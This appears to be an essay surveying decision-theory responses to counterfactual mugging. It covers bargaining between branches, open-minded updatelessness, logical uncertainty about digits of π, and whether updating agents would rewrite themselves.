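Bargaining between branches could provide a limit. In Demski's example, you have $500 and Omega will approach you five times about the same coin toss. You choose the number of payments that maximises the product of your final wealth on heads and your final wealth on tails. This is John Nash's bargaining solution for cases where both sides get nothing if they fail to agree.

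| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Under this deal, you pay twice and then stop. Demski admits that the tails branch gains nothing from it, so it would have to be part of a larger deal. Bargaining limits how much one branch can give up for another. But the anti-mugger's branch could join on the same terms as the heads branch, so bargaining gives no reason to count the heads branch and ignore the anti-mugger's.

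### Possibilities you hadn't thought of

Omega's speech may also make you think of a possibility for the first time. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when this happens. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to its plan. An *open-minded* agent works out what its prior should have been if it had thought of the possibility at the start. It then follows the best policy under that prior that is consistent with its past actions.

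Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. Alice's opponent predicts her policy and moves first. She has considered only normal opponents, who swerve if they predict that she will dare no matter what, so she plans to always dare. Then her opponent dares, and it occurs to her that some opponents might be crazy and always dare.

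Alice's payoff is −10 if she crashes and −1 if she swerves when her opponent dares. Let *p* be the probability she should have assigned to her opponent being crazy. Her expected payoff is −10*p* if she always dares and −1 if she swerves whenever her opponent dares, so she should swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

Alice revises her prior, but she doesn't condition on what she has seen. If *p* were 1/20, she would keep daring even though a normal opponent would have swerved and she could be sure she was about to crash.

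An agent that had never thought of Omega can use the same method. When it hears the speech, it adds Omega's game to its prior, with heads and tails equally likely, and finds that it should have planned to pay. Omega's presence and the coin's result differ here in a way that matters, because an agent can't plan for a game it has never thought of. But adding the game to the prior isn't the same as giving it a probability of 1. If the agent also thinks of the anti-mugger, it has to add that to its prior, and it refuses to pay if it should have given the anti-mugger a probability of 0.5. Someone could make it think of the anti-mugger just by describing one, without giving any evidence that it exists.

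A similar problem arises in Chicken. A normal opponent who knows that Alice is open-minded can dare on purpose to make her think of crazy opponents and swerve. Macé and colleagues would rather let this happen than have her follow a plan that is bad by the prior she now thinks she should have had.

They don't settle how to choose the new prior. One popular proposal, *reverse Bayesianism*, preserves the relative probabilities of the possibilities you had already thought of. It doesn't specify how much probability to give a new possibility, so you can't use it to work out how likely Omega's game should be compared with the anti-mugger.

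Demski wants agents to keep learning which prior is correct. He regards a toss as fair if he can naturally see it as part of a series that seems to settle near half heads, with no other pattern he could exploit. By this standard, one result of tails is no reason to stop giving heads a probability of one half. But if you had met Omega hundreds of times and nobody had ever met an anti-mugger, you might decide that a prior with many anti-muggers was incorrect. There is a principled distinction here, because you would be updating on regularities and not on single outcomes. It could justify paying after a long record of meetings, but in Nesov's story Omega's visit is a single event, just as the toss is.

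### Who gains from ignoring the news?

Demski's distinction between all-upside and mixed-upside cases, in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, suggests another possible answer. His example of an all-upside case is *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the prediction before choosing. If the agent uses this knowledge, it will take both boxes, and the predictor can foresee this and leave the closed box empty. The agent gets the million if it decides to take only the closed box before working anything out.

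An agent could ignore information only in all-upside cases, where doing so leaves it better off in its actual situation. This is a sensible reason to update on some facts and not others, but counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case, so the agent would update on the coin landing tails and refuse to pay.

One commenter objected that the gain goes to another possible self even in Agent Simulates Predictor, because choosing differently can mean that your present situation never arises. Demski agreed, and said that a commitment in an all-upside case rules out possibilities in a way that is definitely an improvement, while a commitment in a mixed-upside case is a gamble. Committing to pay Omega is a gamble on the coin, so it is still a mixed-upside case.

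### Worlds without you

You could also interpret updating as ceasing to care about worlds in which you don't exist, instead of ruling them out. Whether you still care about the heads world depends on what counts as you. If only someone who has heard Omega report tails counts, you stop caring about both the heads world and the anti-mugger's world, and you refuse. If anyone with your past counts, you exist in both worlds and still care about both. Omega and the anti-mugger can't pay you in worlds where you don't exist, so as long as the prizes go to you, this interpretation gives you no reason to care about one of those worlds and not the other.

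It also gives bad advice in other cases. Suppose humanity is equally likely to have survived or died out, and Omega has a button that does nothing except charge you $1 when you press it. Omega gives you the button if humanity survived and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity died out and it predicted that you wouldn't. Otherwise you get no button. If you care only about worlds in which you have the button, you will press it, because people who press it are in worlds where humanity survived. But pressing it has no effect on whether humanity survived, so you lose $1 for no reason.

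You might instead care about some worlds less than others. In the 2020 example, you would pay if you cared fully about the heads world but less than 49.5% as much about the anti-mugger's world. These preferences are consistent, but they don't give someone who cares about money equally in both worlds a reason to pay.

### A digit of π instead of a coin

Nesov discusses the version with a digit of π in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Demski combines it with the weekly mugging, so that Omega keeps using the same digit. An agent that plans from its initial uncertainty about mathematics keeps paying even after it has calculated the digit, whereas an Eventual Learner stops once the calculation is old enough. According to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), an updateless agent would apparently have to keep paying to remain consistent, even if the digit were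 as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

No agent can set aside all of its mathematics, because it needs some to compare the policies. Demski wants the agent to ignore enough mathematics to pay Omega, but not so much that it stops understanding the problem and acts randomly. He doesn't see a clear line between the two. For example, if Omega bets on whether a large number is prime, it is unclear how many quick primality tests the agent may use before choosing its policy.

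A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* used a small model to show the difficulty. The agent uses only short proofs, the predictor uses longer ones, and working out the digit takes an even longer one. The agent pays, because it can prove that paying gains $10,000 on one result and loses $100 on the other. But it can't prove that the digit is too hard for the predictor. If the digit were easy, the model's predictor would reward everyone, so the agent can't work out what refusing would earn. Demski replied that an agent might guess from experience that the digit is hard.

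Mathematics therefore gives even a planner a reason to use some facts and not others. But that reason doesn't apply to Omega's presence, because an agent can compare paying with refusing without being certain that Omega exists, as long as it can think of Omega's game.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggested planning from a prior about physics while continuing to learn about logic. An agent that did this would update on the digit of π. It would not update on Omega's presence or the result of an ordinary coin toss, because both are physical facts.

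### Would the agent rewrite itself?

Critics of these compromises argue that an agent that updates on anything may have a reason to commit in advance to not updating. Suppose an Eventual Learner knows about the weekly mugging before the coin lands. It expects to make about $201,000 if it stops paying after 52 weeks and $495,000 if it pays forever, so it would rewrite itself to never stop if it could. One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* concluded that studying theories that recommend their own replacement is a waste of time, because a program able to rewrite itself won't keep them for long.

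The selective updater has the same problem under the 2020 prior, because before it met either predictor it would have paid to stop itself from paying Omega. Someone who learns about Omega on Monday and commits on Tuesday also has this problem if they would have wanted to bind themselves to a different plan on Sunday.

In 2024, Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT would leave itself unchanged either. That reply is now partly out of date, because he and colleagues sketched some such theorems a year later. The simplest is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same outward behaviour, even if one of them has the agent rewrite itself. Any policy that involves rewriting then has an equally good alternative that doesn't, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

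They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one big choice, so none of its later selves has a separate decision for an earlier self to trust. They also sketch proofs for agents that choose one response at a time, but these need stronger assumptions. One proof requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

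The simplest theorem doesn't rule out Demski's other worry, that ignorance would lead an agent with a broad prior to rewrite itself. A broad prior may include the possibility of beings that reward agents for rewriting themselves, and then two policies with the same outward behaviour needn't be equally good. The theorem therefore shows that an updateless agent can be stable, but only if its prior doesn't favour rewriting for its own sake.

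An open-minded agent doesn't always have a reason to bind itself. Macé and colleagues think it would want to become closed-minded only if staying open-minded took more computation, might give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or led others to treat it differently. Otherwise it can leave its future self free to think of new possibilities.

### Updating on what the predictor holds fixed

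You no longer have an incentive to bind yourself if you update on a fact only when planning from your prior would lead to the same choice. Demski and colleagues show how this can happen with an example in which Omega uses a biased coin, every possible bias is equally likely, and you see some practice tosses before the one that counts. Omega could use either of two methods to decide whether to reward you on heads.

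If Omega asks what you would have done on tails after seeing the same practice tosses, you should use those tosses to estimate the coin's bias. With Nesov's figures, you should pay unless the chance of tails is above 100/101. Suppose instead that Omega rewards you with a probability equal to your chance of paying on tails, averaged over all the practice tosses you might have seen. The practice tosses then make no difference, and you should pay regardless of what they showed. So an agent that plans from its prior acts as if it had updated on the practice tosses when Omega holds them fixed, but not when Omega averages over them.

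In Nesov's story, Omega decides whether to reward you on heads by predicting what you would do if it appeared and reported tails. The prediction varies the coin's result but holds Omega's presence fixed. If nobody else's payments depend on your answer, this is a good reason to update on Omega's presence but not on the coin's result, and it doesn't assume that paying is right. But an anti-mugger doesn't hold Omega's presence fixed, so if your prior includes one, you still have to weigh it against Omega first.
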